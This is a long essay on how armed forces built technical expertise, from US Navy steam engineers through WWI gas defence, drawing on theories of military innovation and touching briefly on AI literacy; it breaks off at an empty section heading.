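# How armed forces built the expertise to control new technologies, from steam engines to artificial intelligence

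## Schools, career fields and doctrine: what military expertise consists of

Military expertise in a new technology is the knowledge an armed force needs to operate a machine, maintain it, recognise when it is failing and decide when to use it. Armed forces have had to build such expertise many times since 1842, when the United States Navy created a corps of engineers to run the steam engines in its warships. They later did the same for poison gas, tanks, aircraft, radar, nuclear reactors, automated air defences and computer networks, and are now doing so for artificial intelligence (AI). At first, few officers understood each technology, and those who did often had no authority over how a ship or unit would fight with it. Services responded with schools, career fields and written doctrine, and nearly every time they argued over whether all officers should learn the technology or a small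 group of specialists should be responsible for it.

### Four instruments

Without a school, a service's knowledge depends on individual curiosity. In 1882 Bradley Fiske, a 28-year-old US Navy officer, concluded that warships would soon need electricity. The navy offered no training in the subject, so he got permission to spend a year studying at an electrical manufacturer's plant. He went on to become a rear admiral with more than 130 inventions. A service cannot plan on having such officers, but a school gives it a fixed course, a common standard and a known number of graduates each year.

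Graduates can leave, however. Fiske later complained that most of the officers and enlisted men who became good at electrical work had left for civilian life. Pay explains much of this. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilian employers paid people of comparable skill roughly $100.

The usual remedy is a career field, a formal occupational category with its own entry, training, posts and promotions. It gives skilled people a sequence of jobs in which their skill counts. But it is still subject to the promotion rules of the whole service, which can work against it. American officers serve under an "up-or-out" system, in which those who miss promotion too often must leave. Critics argue that this pushes highly trained officers with critical skills into early retirement. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation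 that works for the US government, grants that the criticism has some validity but defends the system because officers and personnel chiefs need its predictability to plan ahead. Still, the system is a poor fit for a technician who would happily stay at one rank and keep doing the work.

Doctrine is a service's official written guidance on how to fight and use its equipment. Military personnel change posts every few years, and through doctrine they pass on what they have learned to successors they may never meet. In the foreword to its *Modern War Journal* (2026), the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point warns that technology without doctrine creates vulnerability. This is a practitioner's maxim, not a research finding, and it leaves out the possibility that a service can write a mistake into its doctrine and then train everyone to repeat it.

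The fourth element is the rule on who may command. Navies have long separated line officers, who are eligible to command ships, from staff officers such as engineers and surgeons, who are not. The rule determines whether the same person can have both knowledge of a machine and authority over it. One way to change the rule is amalgamation, which merges a separate specialist corps into the main body of officers.

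Concerns about authority can delay the adoption of a technology even when people know how to use it. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Captains had been in full command of their ships once out of sight of land, but radio let superiors ashore intervene. Better training for radio operators would not have removed that objection.

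### Broad literacy and specialist cadres

Broad literacy means that ordinary officers and troops know a technology well enough to use it and notice when it fails. A specialist cadre is a small group of people whose main career is the technology. Literacy takes a little time from everyone, but it stays shallow and fades without practice. A cadre has deeper knowledge, but its members are hard to recruit and keep, and a commander who knows nothing of the subject cannot judge their advice.

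Electricity shows that a service can want both general skill among its members and a specialist corps. *Engines of Power* (2021 draft), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's study of how armed forces took up electricity, quotes a writer named Pritchard who told the readers of *Nature* in 1877 that every ambitious soldier or sailor "must be something of an electrician". In 1890 Fiske proposed a corps of naval and military electricians. The two proposals were compatible, since gun crews and signallers had to handle electrical equipment every day and somebody had to be able to rebuild a dynamo. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, Captain Eugene Griffin, a vice-president of General Electric, formed a volunteer corps of about a thousand electricians and engineers. Britain set up its Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers in 1942 to maintain and repair equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had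 158,000 officers and men. A corps that size is hardly a small cadre, which shows that the boundary between specialist and general skill loosens once a technology is everywhere.

Specialists can also spread literacy. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Nolan Sweeney (2025) imagines an AI engineer career field whose members go to ordinary squadrons. The engineers would watch airmen at work, build small tools for them, and test how operators misuse those tools. The engineers and the squadron would learn from each other. Sweeney's example is hypothetical, so the brief offers no evidence that the design works.

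An operator who understands a system should avoid two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Training is the obvious remedy for both, but a person may understand a system well and still defer to it when there are only ten seconds to decide.

### Four accounts of how armed forces change

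Scholars of military innovation have mostly asked why some services change and others do not. Their answers imply different views of where expertise should be located.

Stephen Peter Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1994) that peacetime military change comes from the politics of promotion. In Rosen's account, respected senior officers notice a shift in the security environment and develop a new theory of victory, an idea of how the next war could be won. They turn that theory into tasks for units to practise and create promotion paths for the officers who practise them. This is slow because a lieutenant who joins a new arm needs decades to reach a rank with influence over budgets and doctrine. If Rosen is right, a new arm will grow where its young officers can rise to high command and stall where they cannot, however good its equipment. Schools will achieve little unless their graduates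 have a path to promotion, and the rules on who may command will matter greatly.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state adopting an innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations. According to Horowitz's earlier dissertation, states that cannot or will not adopt an innovation look for a counter, form an alliance or shift towards neutrality. The theory predicts that expensive innovations will stay with rich states, and that services with the money but no ability to reorganise will fail to adopt innovations that upset existing careers and routines. Horowitz counts an innovation as major when it shifts the core competencies of a military organisation or "the tasks that the average soldiers perform". Adoption therefore requires new schools and career fields as well as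 hardware.

The financial cost of adopting a technology is easy to count. The organisational change it requires is much harder to measure, and critics have challenged this part of the theory. Horowitz extended the theory to terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, using a group's age as a sign of how rigid it had become. In an exchange on H-Diplo | ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, critics replied that age did not fit the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better measure. If scholars cannot agree on how to measure an organisation's capacity to change, they can too easily infer that capacity afterwards from the fact that the organisation changed.

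Ding and Dafoe think the kind of technology matters. They study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and bring their full benefits only when other equipment and habits change around them. The published version of their article (Ding and Dafoe 2023) compares how Britain and Russia handled electricity, which is a general-purpose technology, and the submarine, which is not, before and during the First World War.

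Russia's military trained scientists, subsidised industry and ran a mine school impressive enough that Japan sent a delegation to it in 1877. But the civilian economy was weak in electrical firms and skilled workers. At Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 men, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read detailed Russian communications and marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt them. Russian submarines did much better. In the Baltic, boats of the Bars class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank fifteen. Submarines needed only a narrow group of experts, which Russia could train, whereas electrification needed people with electrical skills nearly everywhere.

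They predict that armed forces with access to a wide base of engineers will gain more from AI than those with a few star researchers. This supports broad literacy less than it may seem to, because the wide base in their argument consists largely of civilian engineers and technicians. An air force could draw on plenty of them while its pilots and commanders knew almost nothing about AI. They acknowledge that their argument rests on a single case.

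Rosen, Horowitz, and Ding and Dafoe mainly ask who manages to change, while Kendrick Kuo, now a professor at George Mason University, asks whether the change does any good. His dissertation, *Military Magic* (2022), describes innovation as a balance between creating new ways of fighting and destroying old ones. A service is most likely to get the balance wrong when its commitments grow while its resources shrink. Senior officers then gamble on a radically new capability to cover the gap, and strip resources from the traditional ones to support it. When war comes, the new capability is not enough on its own, the enemy exploits the loss of the old ones, and combat units have to recover skills that their service had abandoned.

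Kuo tests the theory on three sets of cases: British and German armoured forces between the world wars and then in the North African desert; the US Navy's and US Air Force's preparations for strategic air warfare and their record in Korea; and the US Army's successive redesigns of its divisions between 1952 and 1965. Applied to expertise, the theory predicts that the courses a service closes and the career fields it lets decline may matter as much as the ones it opens. The argument fills a gap left by Rosen, who set mistaken innovations aside after an extensive search turned up no clear-cut case in the American military. *On Optimism about New Military Technologies* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, nevertheless documents a long-standing pattern of American overconfidence about how useful new technologies would be, even in the short run.

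A single case can support several of these accounts, since they answer different questions. Rosen and Kuo conflict the most. Promotion paths drive change because they give a generation of officers a stake in the new weapon. In a service short of money, the same paths could leave nobody senior enough to defend the older skills.

### Tests and their limits

Four tests apply to each technology from steam to AI. Performance in war matters most and is the hardest to interpret. For example, Ding and Dafoe quote George Back, a former chief signal officer in the US Army, and the military historian George Thompson, who both blamed the Russian defeat at Tannenberg largely on the near-total lack of signals. That leaves open how much other failings contributed. Accidents provide evidence in peacetime, but only alongside records of how much a service used the machine, because a unit that never uses its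 equipment will have no accidents with it.

Time taken is the period from the first working device to routine use. The British navy introduced electric firing of its guns in the early 1870s, and by 1914 about half its battle fleet had director firing, in which one central position controls all the guns. Forty years looks slow, but if Kuo is right, quick adoption may be more dangerous. The remaining test is whether the skill survived when attention lapsed, after a war ended, a budget fell or a powerful patron retired. A skill that survived was built into the schools, posts and manuals, while one that vanished had probably depended on a few enthusiasts.

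The evidence has serious limits. It consists of eight historical cases and one unfinished one, most of them American or British, chosen because they were documented. This selection favors disasters, which produce inquiries and detailed records, and successes, which scholars of innovation have preferred to study. A service that absorbed a new machine quietly and competently may hardly appear in the record. In every case, many causes also changed together, including money, the enemy, industry and the people in charge. Comparing paired cases, as Ding and Dafoe do with electricity and submarines, rules out some rival explanations but not others.

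Applying lessons from older technologies to AI requires a further inference. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She found that the comparison often helped even where the technologies differed, because it gave researchers concepts, steered them away from policies that would fail and widened the range of proposals they would consider. These uses are not forecasts. Ding and Dafoe themselves note that some AI systems, unlike electricity, are autonomous. Automated air defence is the older technology closest to AI in this respect.

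## Steam engines: separate engineers or engineers in command, 1842 to today

The captain of a sailing warship controlled its every movement, and long practice at sailing had qualified him for the post. Steam gave engineers part of that control. American warships of the later nineteenth century usually cruised under sail to save coal and steamed into battle, so their speed and manoeuvring in a fight depended on engineers, who were not eligible to command. In *Convergent Corps*, a short history for the Naval Historical Foundation, Zach Kopin traces line officers' resentment of engineers to this loss of control. The US Navy took 57 years to decide between keeping its engineers in a separate corps and making every line officer an engineer, and Congress reopened the question in 2018.

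### Engineers without command

Robert Fulton built the first American steam warship in 1814, but for decades the navy had so few steamers that it hired civilian engineers. Congress authorised an engineer corps in 1842. Its members at first had the title of engineer but no rank. According to an article on officers' careers from the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent professional society, they remained below line officers in rank and pay even as their work became more important in battle. The first engineer-in-chief had a background in law and diplomacy and knew no engineering. Admiral Hyman Rickover (1974), the engineer who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, pointed out in a speech on this history that such a man could neither speak for the engineers nor judge their technical problems.

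The Civil War raised the engineers' standing for a few years. The Union had to blockade more than 3,000 miles of coast, which sailing ships could not do against steam-powered blockade runners. In 1862 Congress created a Bureau of Steam Engineering, and in 1864 the Naval Academy began training engineer cadets.

After the war the navy went back to sail, and captains took firemen out of the engine room to handle sails. When one chief engineer protested that he had no men left to overhaul the machinery, his captain told him to make the repairs at night. In 1883 the acting head of the steam bureau warned that a private shipowner who employed so few engineers could not insure his ship and would risk criminal prosecution.

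Meanwhile the two groups quarrelled over rank. In 1871 engineers received positive rank, meaning the same ranks as other officers. Some engineers now outranked the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, and line officers complained that these engineers no longer considered themselves his subordinates. In 1878 hundreds of line officers signed a letter to the Secretary of the Navy blaming the change for a "deterioration of discipline". The signers included George Dewey, Alfred Thayer Mahan and Ensign Bradley Fiske, the future advocate of electricity. The engineers replied that they claimed superiority only over officers junior to them, never over the executive officer, and that everyone on board served at the captain's pleasure. The two sides' stated positions were close, but the dispute lasted another twenty years.

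Congress abolished the separate engineer cadets in 1882 and gave all naval cadets a common curriculum. The reform had less effect than it might have because graduates still went into separate corps with different prospects. One writer later recalled that a line cadet in the years before the merger learned just enough engineering "to ornament his education".

By the late 1890s the navy could either strengthen the engineer corps or merge it into the line. George Melville, the chief of the steam bureau, told Congress that he was tired of being the navy's bastard son. Theodore Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, favoured a merger, and The Spectator (1900) reported his reasoning approvingly to British readers. Roosevelt argued that machinery now worked the turrets as well as the propellers, so an officer in a turret was already doing an engineer's job, and it made no sense to have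 a separate corps for only part of the ship's machinery. The Personnel Act of 1899 merged the engineer corps into the line. Melville cautioned that the law would work only if line officers accepted their engineering duties in good faith.

The war with Spain in 1898 had just shown the danger of captains not understanding engines. Off Santiago de Cuba, many captains in the blockading squadron shut down boilers to save coal. The captain of the battleship *Oregon* urged his engineer, Robert Milligan, to do the same. Milligan said he would obey if the captain gave the order in writing and let him submit a written protest, and the captain dropped the idea. When the Spanish ships came out, the *Oregon* was one of the few American ships they could not outrun. Rickover told the story as a lesson in line officers' ignorance. It also supports a separate corps, since Milligan's career with engines enabled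 him to resist the captain. A young line officer on a short engine-room tour might not have known enough to object.

### Thirteen corps and ninety-two officers

Opponents of the merger were still arguing against it in 1906. Their favourite argument was that specialisation had become the norm, and that a ship with engines needs engineers just as a man with bad eyes needs an eye doctor. Rear Admiral Stephen Luce, a much respected retired officer, published an article supporting them. A defender of the merger replied in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, by calculating how many officers a battleship would need if it specialised as thoroughly as doctors did ashore.

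He listed thirteen corps. He gave ten officers each to boilers, steam engines, fire control and the deck, twenty to the gun turrets, and four each to command, navigation, compasses, ordnance, torpedoes, electricity, wireless and signals. The total was 92 officers, and he asked where they would all live.

He called this a "jest spoken in sober earnest", and it is a caricature. His opponents were defending one corps, which had served in American ships for more than half a century, and nobody had asked for a compass corps. He also reached his total by assuming, for effect, that a specialist can do only his own duty and that every corps must therefore carry its own replacements for sickness and casualties.

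The point about replacements is sound, though. Suppose eight duties each need two officers at work and two in reserve. Separate corps would have to carry sixteen spare officers, while a ship whose officers could replace one another might manage with five or six, because all eight duties are unlikely to lose people at once. This matters a great deal on a warship, which has a fixed number of bunks and may be weeks from port. The writer noted that even the ship's doctor, whom his opponents held up as the model specialist, was a general practitioner at sea. He also repeated a wardroom story about a British ship at Montevideo that could not sail because its navigator had died, but admitted that such stories may have been exaggerated in retelling.

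He argued less convincingly that gunnery and electricity, which had never had a separate corps, had advanced faster than steam engineering. American gunnery was poor. By Rickover's figures, 1.3 per cent of the shots at Santiago hit, and in 1901 three battleships fired 185 times at a hulk from about a mile and a half and hit it once. The line officer in charge of ordnance also overrode the navy's chief constructor on the design of the *Kentucky* class and fixed the smaller turrets on top of the larger ones, so both had to point at the same target. Rickover was an engineer and hardly neutral, and he granted that other navies may have shot as badly then. Still, the gunnery record offers little support for leaving a technical subject to generalists.

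The writer's attack on Luce was even weaker. He showed that Luce had pleaded for sails on cruisers as late as 1890, but that mistake did not show that Luce was wrong about engineers.

The saving in replacements is real only if the replacements are competent, and training them takes time. Another 1906 contributor to the U.S. Naval Institute, who supported the merger, thought the Naval Academy lacked that time. The 1899 law had added engineering to a four-year course that was already full. The navy was also short of officers and had begun graduating midshipmen after three and a half years, which crammed the last year's work into six months. Midshipmen fired guns with electric primers long before they learned the basics of electricity. Yet they learned far more engineering than before, working their way from the vise-bench through the foundry and boiler shop to running turbines. The writer wanted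 a fifth year at Annapolis, after which graduates would become ensigns at once instead of first spending two years at sea, and so receive their commissions a year sooner than they did in 1906.

### The *Bennington*

On 21 July 1905 a boiler exploded in the gunboat *Bennington* as it prepared to leave San Diego. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Today in Naval History* lists one officer and 65 enlisted men killed; other accounts give slightly lower figures.

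The navy's court of inquiry found that a fireman with orders to close an air cock on boiler B had shut the valve to its steam gauge by mistake. The needle dropped to zero, but neither he nor the petty officer on watch noticed, and they kept stoking. When the gauge on the neighbouring boiler read 135 pounds per square inch, the gauge on boiler B still read zero. The safety valves should have opened at 145 pounds, but nobody saw them lift. The court found no record that the valves had been overhauled since July 1904, and the hand gear for testing them did not work. When a small leak appeared, the men sent for the boilermaker and kept the fires going. A furnace flue then collapsed, and scalding steam filled the ship.

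The three enlisted men whom the court blamed had all died. The only survivor it recommended for trial was Ensign Charles Wade, who had run the engineering department since October 1904. The court faulted him for taking a subordinate's word that the safety valve had been overhauled and for failing to have the valves tested. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *American Bonaparte*, Secretary of the Navy Charles Bonaparte rejected the court's finding that discipline on board had been excellent. He ordered the captain, Commander Lucien Young, to stand trial as well.

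Accounts of the verdicts conflict. The Utah newspaper item *Commander Young Guilty* reported a belief in naval circles that the court-martial had convicted both men on lesser counts and sentenced them to a reprimand. A later account based on the trial records says that both men were acquitted and that the board implied the navy had erred in giving so young an officer so complex a job. The Naval Historical Center's *Boiler Explosion on USS Bennington, 21 July 1905* also reports that official investigations found no negligence, although the court of inquiry had used the word "negligence" about Wade.

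Critics outside the navy blamed the system before the inquiry had reported. *Some Hints to Navy Department*, which the *San Francisco Call* reprinted from a shipping paper in August 1905, claimed that no merchant steamer could have suffered such an accident. It said merchant ships had permanent engine-room crews who knew every part of their machinery and outside surveyors who inspected it, whereas the navy inspected its own ships. Its guess at the cause was wrong, but the complaint about inspection fits a ship whose safety valves had gone a year without a recorded overhaul.

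According to Rickover, Wade had never stood an engine-room watch before he became chief engineer. Rickover treated the disaster as an extreme case of line officers neglecting engineering. It is the strongest evidence against the merger, because before 1899 the post would probably have gone to a member of the engineer corps, and an experienced engineer would have been more likely to insist on testing the valves himself.

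Other causes had nothing to do with the merger. The men who misread the boiler were enlisted engine-room hands, whom the 1899 law did not affect. The navy was also expanding faster than it could train officers. Three days before the explosion, Young had written to his admiral that he had only four officers for duty, "young and inexperienced", and needed two more with experience, according to the newspaper report *Did Not Have Enough Officers*. A separate corps would have needed recruits from the same limited supply. A single explosion also does not show that boilers were safer before 1899. The *Bennington* explosion does show that the navy had given line officers the engineers' duties without making sure that they first had the engineers' training, the danger Melville had foreseen.

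### A school and a restricted group

The navy responded by keeping the merger and adding specialists. On 9 June 1909 the Secretary of the Navy signed an order establishing a school of marine engineering at Annapolis, with ten officers as students, two instructors and two attic rooms. By 1912 it had become the Postgraduate Department of the Naval Academy, with 25 students and courses in ordnance, electrical engineering, radio, naval construction and civil engineering. Congress gave it the power to grant degrees in 1945, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS History*. It moved to Monterey, California, in 1951 with about 500 students.

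The school taught line officers who had already been to sea, but they also needed a career in which to use what they had learned. The naval appropriations act of 29 August 1916 allowed the navy to assign officers to "engineering duty only". These officers belonged to the line but gave up any prospect of commanding a ship. In 1940 the U.S. Congress amended the provision to state that they could succeed to command only on shore, and then only if the Secretary of the Navy authorised it. The 1940 act also cut the number of rear admirals among them to six.

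Between the world wars, an officer typically entered this group after six or seven years at sea, two years of advanced study and more sea duty. By then he had served about fifteen years. Rickover credited the system with producing able designers for the fleet the navy built in the 1930s. Specialists designed ships and supervised repairs, while line officers ran the engines at sea.

In *Specialization Versus Amalgamation* (1921), Lieutenant Commander S. J. Zeigler doubted that one officer could do both line and specialist work. He was defending his own Construction Corps, the navy's ship designers, against a merger like the one that had ended the engineer corps. He described an imaginary line officer who studies ship design from the age of 24 to 27, forgets most of it during three years at sea, then gets two years ashore to relearn it. By fifty, this officer has spent perhaps ten years on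 his speciality and is no longer a candidate for important commands. Zeigler also thought that the effects of losing the engineer corps would appear only slowly, because the old engineers would keep up the standard until they retired. Young officers who feared that promotion boards preferred all-rounders were perhaps already avoiding engineering courses.

Zeigler offered this last point as a suspicion and gave no figures, but Rosen's theory of promotion would predict it, and some senior officers gave advice that encouraged it. During the First World War, Admiral Samuel Robison told Chester Nimitz, later commander of the Pacific Fleet, to turn from engineering to leading men. Congress merged the Construction Corps in 1940 anyway, but its officers became engineering duty officers and so could remain full-time specialists, the arrangement Zeigler had most wanted to protect.

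The navy found it harder to keep engineering knowledge among ordinary line officers. Before the Second World War, they had to qualify in running their ship's engineering department. The requirement lapsed after the war, and Rickover complained in 1974 that a captain could take command of a conventionally powered ship without ever having served in its engine room. Repeated breakdowns later forced the navy to require prospective captains to qualify as engineering officer of the watch and take a course on the material condition of ships, modelled on the nuclear navy's practice.

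### The Royal Navy tries a merger and gives it up

Britain also tried to merge its deck officers and engineers. Under the scheme that Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, announced in 1902, future officers of both kinds entered together at about the age of twelve, shared the same schooling, and were to choose between deck and engine room only later. In March 1903, the Admiralty's spokesman told the House of Commons that the navy needed officers with a common training because machinery now steered the ship, worked the guns and even supplied the air below decks (Hansard, 1903). Critics predicted that few boys would choose the engine room, but he was "quite certain" that boys would choose it if they received a first-class engineering education.

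*Selection and Early Career Education of Executive Officers in the Royal Navy* (Romans, 2012) traces the scheme's gradual dismantling between the wars and concludes that many of its assumptions were wrong. Two weaknesses probably hurt it most. Officers who chose engineering left the surest route to command, an incentive problem that the critics had understood better than the Admiralty. The curriculum also had to train seamen and engineers together, which left little room for the depth that warship machinery increasingly required. The Spectator (1906) thought the scheme ingenious but noted that common entry raised costs for every family to the same level, which narrowed the pool of boys. In 1925 the Admiralty put engineers back into a separate category without military command, a decision that many of them remembered as the "Great Betrayal".

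The Royal Navy then improved the separate branch. In 1946 it set up an electrical branch that taught officers general principles, reasoning that no one could know every piece of equipment in detail. In the 1950s, committees put engineers, supply officers and those seaman officers no longer marked out for sea command on a single list, so that they shared some posts. After a review in 1959 and 1960, the navy combined the mechanical and electrical engineers.

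In the late 1960s, Willcock and Ward, two commanders who worked on officer planning, reported in *The General List Engineer Officer* that recruitment still fell short of what the branch needed. They estimated that a change in the number of entrants would take 25 years to have much effect on the number of commanders. According to the Naval Institute's article on careers, British engineers now hold the same ranks as warfare officers, and a ship's chief engineer is second only to the captain in responsibility. The old grievance over rank is settled, but command is still open only to warfare officers.

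### The closed course and the collisions of 2017

American surface warfare officers, the line officers who serve in and command surface ships, remained generalists after 1899. They typically rotate between engineering, weapons and deck jobs, often in different kinds of ship, before reaching command. Their first months of training are important because they have much to learn and little time in any one post. In 2003 the navy replaced its basic classroom course for new surface officers, which had lasted several months, with computer-based training. New ensigns went straight to their ships with a set of discs to study between watches. This saved money and filled posts sooner, but it left much of the teaching to crews who were already busy. In 2012 the navy brought back a classroom course of about two months.

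In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors, and in August the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Suspicion immediately fell on the old school.

Investigators did find serious failures of training. The *McCain*'s captain had ordered the crew to split control of steering and speed between two consoles. In doing so, the crew transferred steering to the other console without realising it, and the helmsman believed he had lost control. While they tried to recover, the ship turned into the tanker's path. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, concluded that weak navy oversight had left the crew with too little training and poor bridge procedures. Some of those on watch were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a different steering system. On the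 *Fitzgerald*, the bridge team failed to give way in time and hardly communicated with the officers tracking ships by radar.

They also named causes that classroom courses could not have removed. The design of the *McCain*'s touch-screen controls made the accidental transfer easy. The *Fitzgerald*'s crew was tired, and its captain had not planned adequately for crowded waters. The navy kept its ships in Japan so busy that crews lacked time to train. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications of the cruisers and destroyers based there had expired by June 2017.

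The dates also weaken the case against the 2003 decision. The captains had joined before the old school closed, and most of the junior officers standing watch had joined after classroom teaching resumed. The officers most likely to have learned from discs were the department heads in between, who supervised the juniors. In early 2018 the navy tested 164 junior officers who had already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge, and only 27 completed the test without raising concerns. This suggests that the problem went beyond the discs, since the restored classroom course and experience on board had evidently not been enough.

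In response to the collisions, the House of Representatives tried to end the generalist career for surface officers. Its version of the 2019 defence act would have created two career paths by 2021, one in ship engineering and the other in operations and combat systems. Congress dropped the provision and ordered a GAO study instead. The Naval Institute article argued that a complete split would be highly disruptive and set out milder options. The navy could keep officers in one class of ship, much as naval aviators stay with one type of aircraft. Alternatively, it could have junior officers concentrate on either engineering or combat systems, then pair one of each as captain and second-in-command. This would give a ship's leadership both kinds of knowledge without reviving the engineer corps, although neither officer would know as much as a full specialist.

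In 2021 GAO reported that selected foreign navies and other American maritime professions generally used specialist careers, while the US Navy used a generalist one. The navy had not fundamentally changed its surface officers' career path for more than a century. Surface officers also left their community earlier and at higher rates than officers in comparable parts of the navy. The surface officers GAO surveyed thought, by about four to one, that specialised careers would prepare them better for their duties. This is strong evidence of dissatisfaction but weaker evidence about safety, because officers' preferences do not show whether specialists have fewer collisions. GAO recommended that the navy regularly evaluate alternative career paths, including specialised ones.

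## Poison gas: a threat every soldier had to understand, 1915 to 1918

While a steam warship could depend on the few dozen people aboard who understood its boilers, an army under gas attack could not rely on its chemists alone. A small group of specialists could release gas, but each soldier in its path had only seconds to put on his own mask. Armies therefore needed specialists for attack and basic knowledge of gas among all soldiers for defence, and they had to develop both in the middle of a war.

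The first large gas attack came on 22 April 1915 near Ypres in Belgium, where German engineers released 168 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders. According to Charles Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War 1* (1984), a study for the US Army's staff college, two French divisions collapsed and left a gap more than four miles wide. The attackers, who had only cotton wadding over their faces, did not want to follow the gas any further that night.

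### Specialists for attack, discipline for defence

The British army searched its ranks for graduate chemists and found 21, who landed in France on 15 May 1915, according to The Long, Long Trail's *Special battalions and companies of the Royal Engineers*. It then recruited men with chemical training, relaxed the height and weight limits for them and made them corporals at once. They formed Special Companies, which released gas from cylinders in the first British gas attack, at Loos that September. General Douglas Haig went ahead although nobody could be sure the slight morning breeze would hold. On the right the gas rolled into the German trenches, but on the left it drifted back over British infantry waiting to attack. The original four companies nevertheless grew to 21 by 1917.

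Housewives made the first masks, in which a strip of veiling held a chemically soaked pad over the nose and mouth. In 1916 the army introduced the small box respirator, which had a hose running from the facepiece to a filter canister on the chest. The wearer breathed through a mouthpiece and wore a nose clip. British officers came to see gas defence as "largely a question of discipline" that the fighting arms, rather than doctors, had to run.

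Discipline worked best against gases the troops had learned to recognise. British gas casualties had been falling until July 1917, when the Germans introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid that burns skin, eyes and lungs hours after contact. In the first attack, British infantry saw the shells burst but smelled and felt nothing, so they decided the Germans were bluffing and left their masks off.

### The Americans borrow the expertise

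The United States entered the war in April 1917 with no gas masks and no idea how to train troops to use them. Manufacturers hurriedly made 20,088 masks, but British experts rejected them because they let through a gas the Germans were increasingly using. The army put its Medical Department in charge of gas training, although the department's officers had never dealt with gas warfare. In October Britain lent a gas officer and a non-commissioned officer to each of 36 American training camps. Their leader, Major S. J. M. Auld, helped write the American army's gas manual. He and his colleagues objected to putting doctors in charge of gas defence, and in January 1918 the General Staff transferred the training to the Corps of Engineers.

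The American Expeditionary Forces, General John Pershing's army in France, set up their own Gas Service under Amos Fries, an engineer who had come to organise roads. On 27 May 1918, four months after American troops took over a stretch of the front, Pershing's headquarters set out a standard chain of gas officers. Armies, corps and divisions each had one on the commander's staff. Every regiment and battalion was to appoint a gas officer and an NCO to assist him, and every company was to have two gas NCOs. These officers and NCOs trained at gas schools, inspected masks and dugouts, and could report directly to Fries as well as to their own commanders.

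Commanders remained responsible for defence, however, and below division level an officer did the gas work on top of his other duties. In June President Woodrow Wilson combined the scattered gas agencies into a separate branch of the army, the Chemical Warfare Service. This gave the specialists their own organisation but no power over the units they advised. Fries told gas officers to "go out and sell gas to the army". One staff officer agreed to fire gas shells only if the gas officer guaranteed in writing that they would not cause a single American casualty.

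### Six seconds

The British allowed six seconds for putting on the box respirator. Heller could not find the reason for this limit. The soldier held his breath, knocked off his helmet, gripped his rifle between his legs and pulled the mask from the case on his chest. He pushed his chin into the facepiece, drew the elastic over his head, bit on the mouthpiece and closed the nose clip through the fabric. Then he ran his hands round the edge to check the seal. Officers realised that frightened men who were told to hold their breath took a deep breath first, so the Americans changed the instruction to "stop breathing". Gas officers complained that many commanders were satisfied once their men met the time limit, even though a proper fit mattered more.

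Few Americans practised enough to make the drill automatic. Six of the thirty divisions that saw combat had no gas training before they sailed. The standard three-month course in France set aside two days for gas, later cut to six hours. In the summer of 1918 the army required every soldier leaving America to have a certificate of gas training. It required a certificate for no other skill, but it usually ignored the rule. At the ports of Brest and St-Nazaire, instructors fitted new arrivals with masks, lectured them and put them in a chamber of tear gas for five to ten minutes. At peak times they processed more than 2,000 men a day.

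### A company under mustard gas

After the armistice, the American Expeditionary Forces set out their rules in *Defense Against Gas* (1919). The rules reflect what the army had learned by the end of the war, so many companies had fought without such complete instructions.

Soldiers within three kilometres of the front carried their masks on their chests, even while asleep. Gas NCOs inspected the masks daily, and the men shaved so that the masks would seal. Their company chose an alternative position in advance. If the gas officer expected mustard shells, the men rubbed protective ointment on the parts of the body that sweated most.

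Every group of sleeping men had a sentry. When he noticed a faint smell of mustard or garlic, or suspected gas for any other reason, he shouted "Gas!", put on his mask and then sounded a horn, rattle or steel triangle. Everyone immediately put on a mask. Men in dugouts lowered the blanket curtains, put out fires and blocked the flues. The company warned battalion headquarters and the units beside it. This was a simple version of the reporting that the combat information center later did with radar on ships.

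The men then had to keep their masks on, which was difficult. A captured German document recommended firing mustard gas between one and four in the morning, so that the smell would fade and the defenders would unmask before the rising sun evaporated the liquid left on the ground. Only an officer advised by a gas officer or gas NCO could therefore order masks off, although an isolated group could rely on its senior NCO. Even the advisers could make mistakes, because men who had been testing the air for hours gradually lost their ability to smell mustard gas. A soldier who unmasked without permission and became a casualty was recorded as wounded "not in the line of duty".

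Once the gas officer or a gas NCO identified mustard gas, the company was to move upwind to its alternative position and stay away for three days or until a gas officer declared the ground safe. Sentries blocked the paths into the area. Men with liquid on their skin washed with soap and water. Even slightly gassed men left the area as casualties, exerting themselves as little as possible. A disinfecting squad in oiled suits spread chloride of lime on the shell holes and covered it with earth.

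All this depended on the condition "if the tactical situation permits". A company with orders to hold its ground had to wear masks continuously, avoid sitting or lying on contaminated earth and wait for relief. According to the manual, mustard gas would outlast troops' ability to keep their masks on. At that point even perfect drill could not save a company, and its safety depended on a commander who might be miles away.

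### What gas cost

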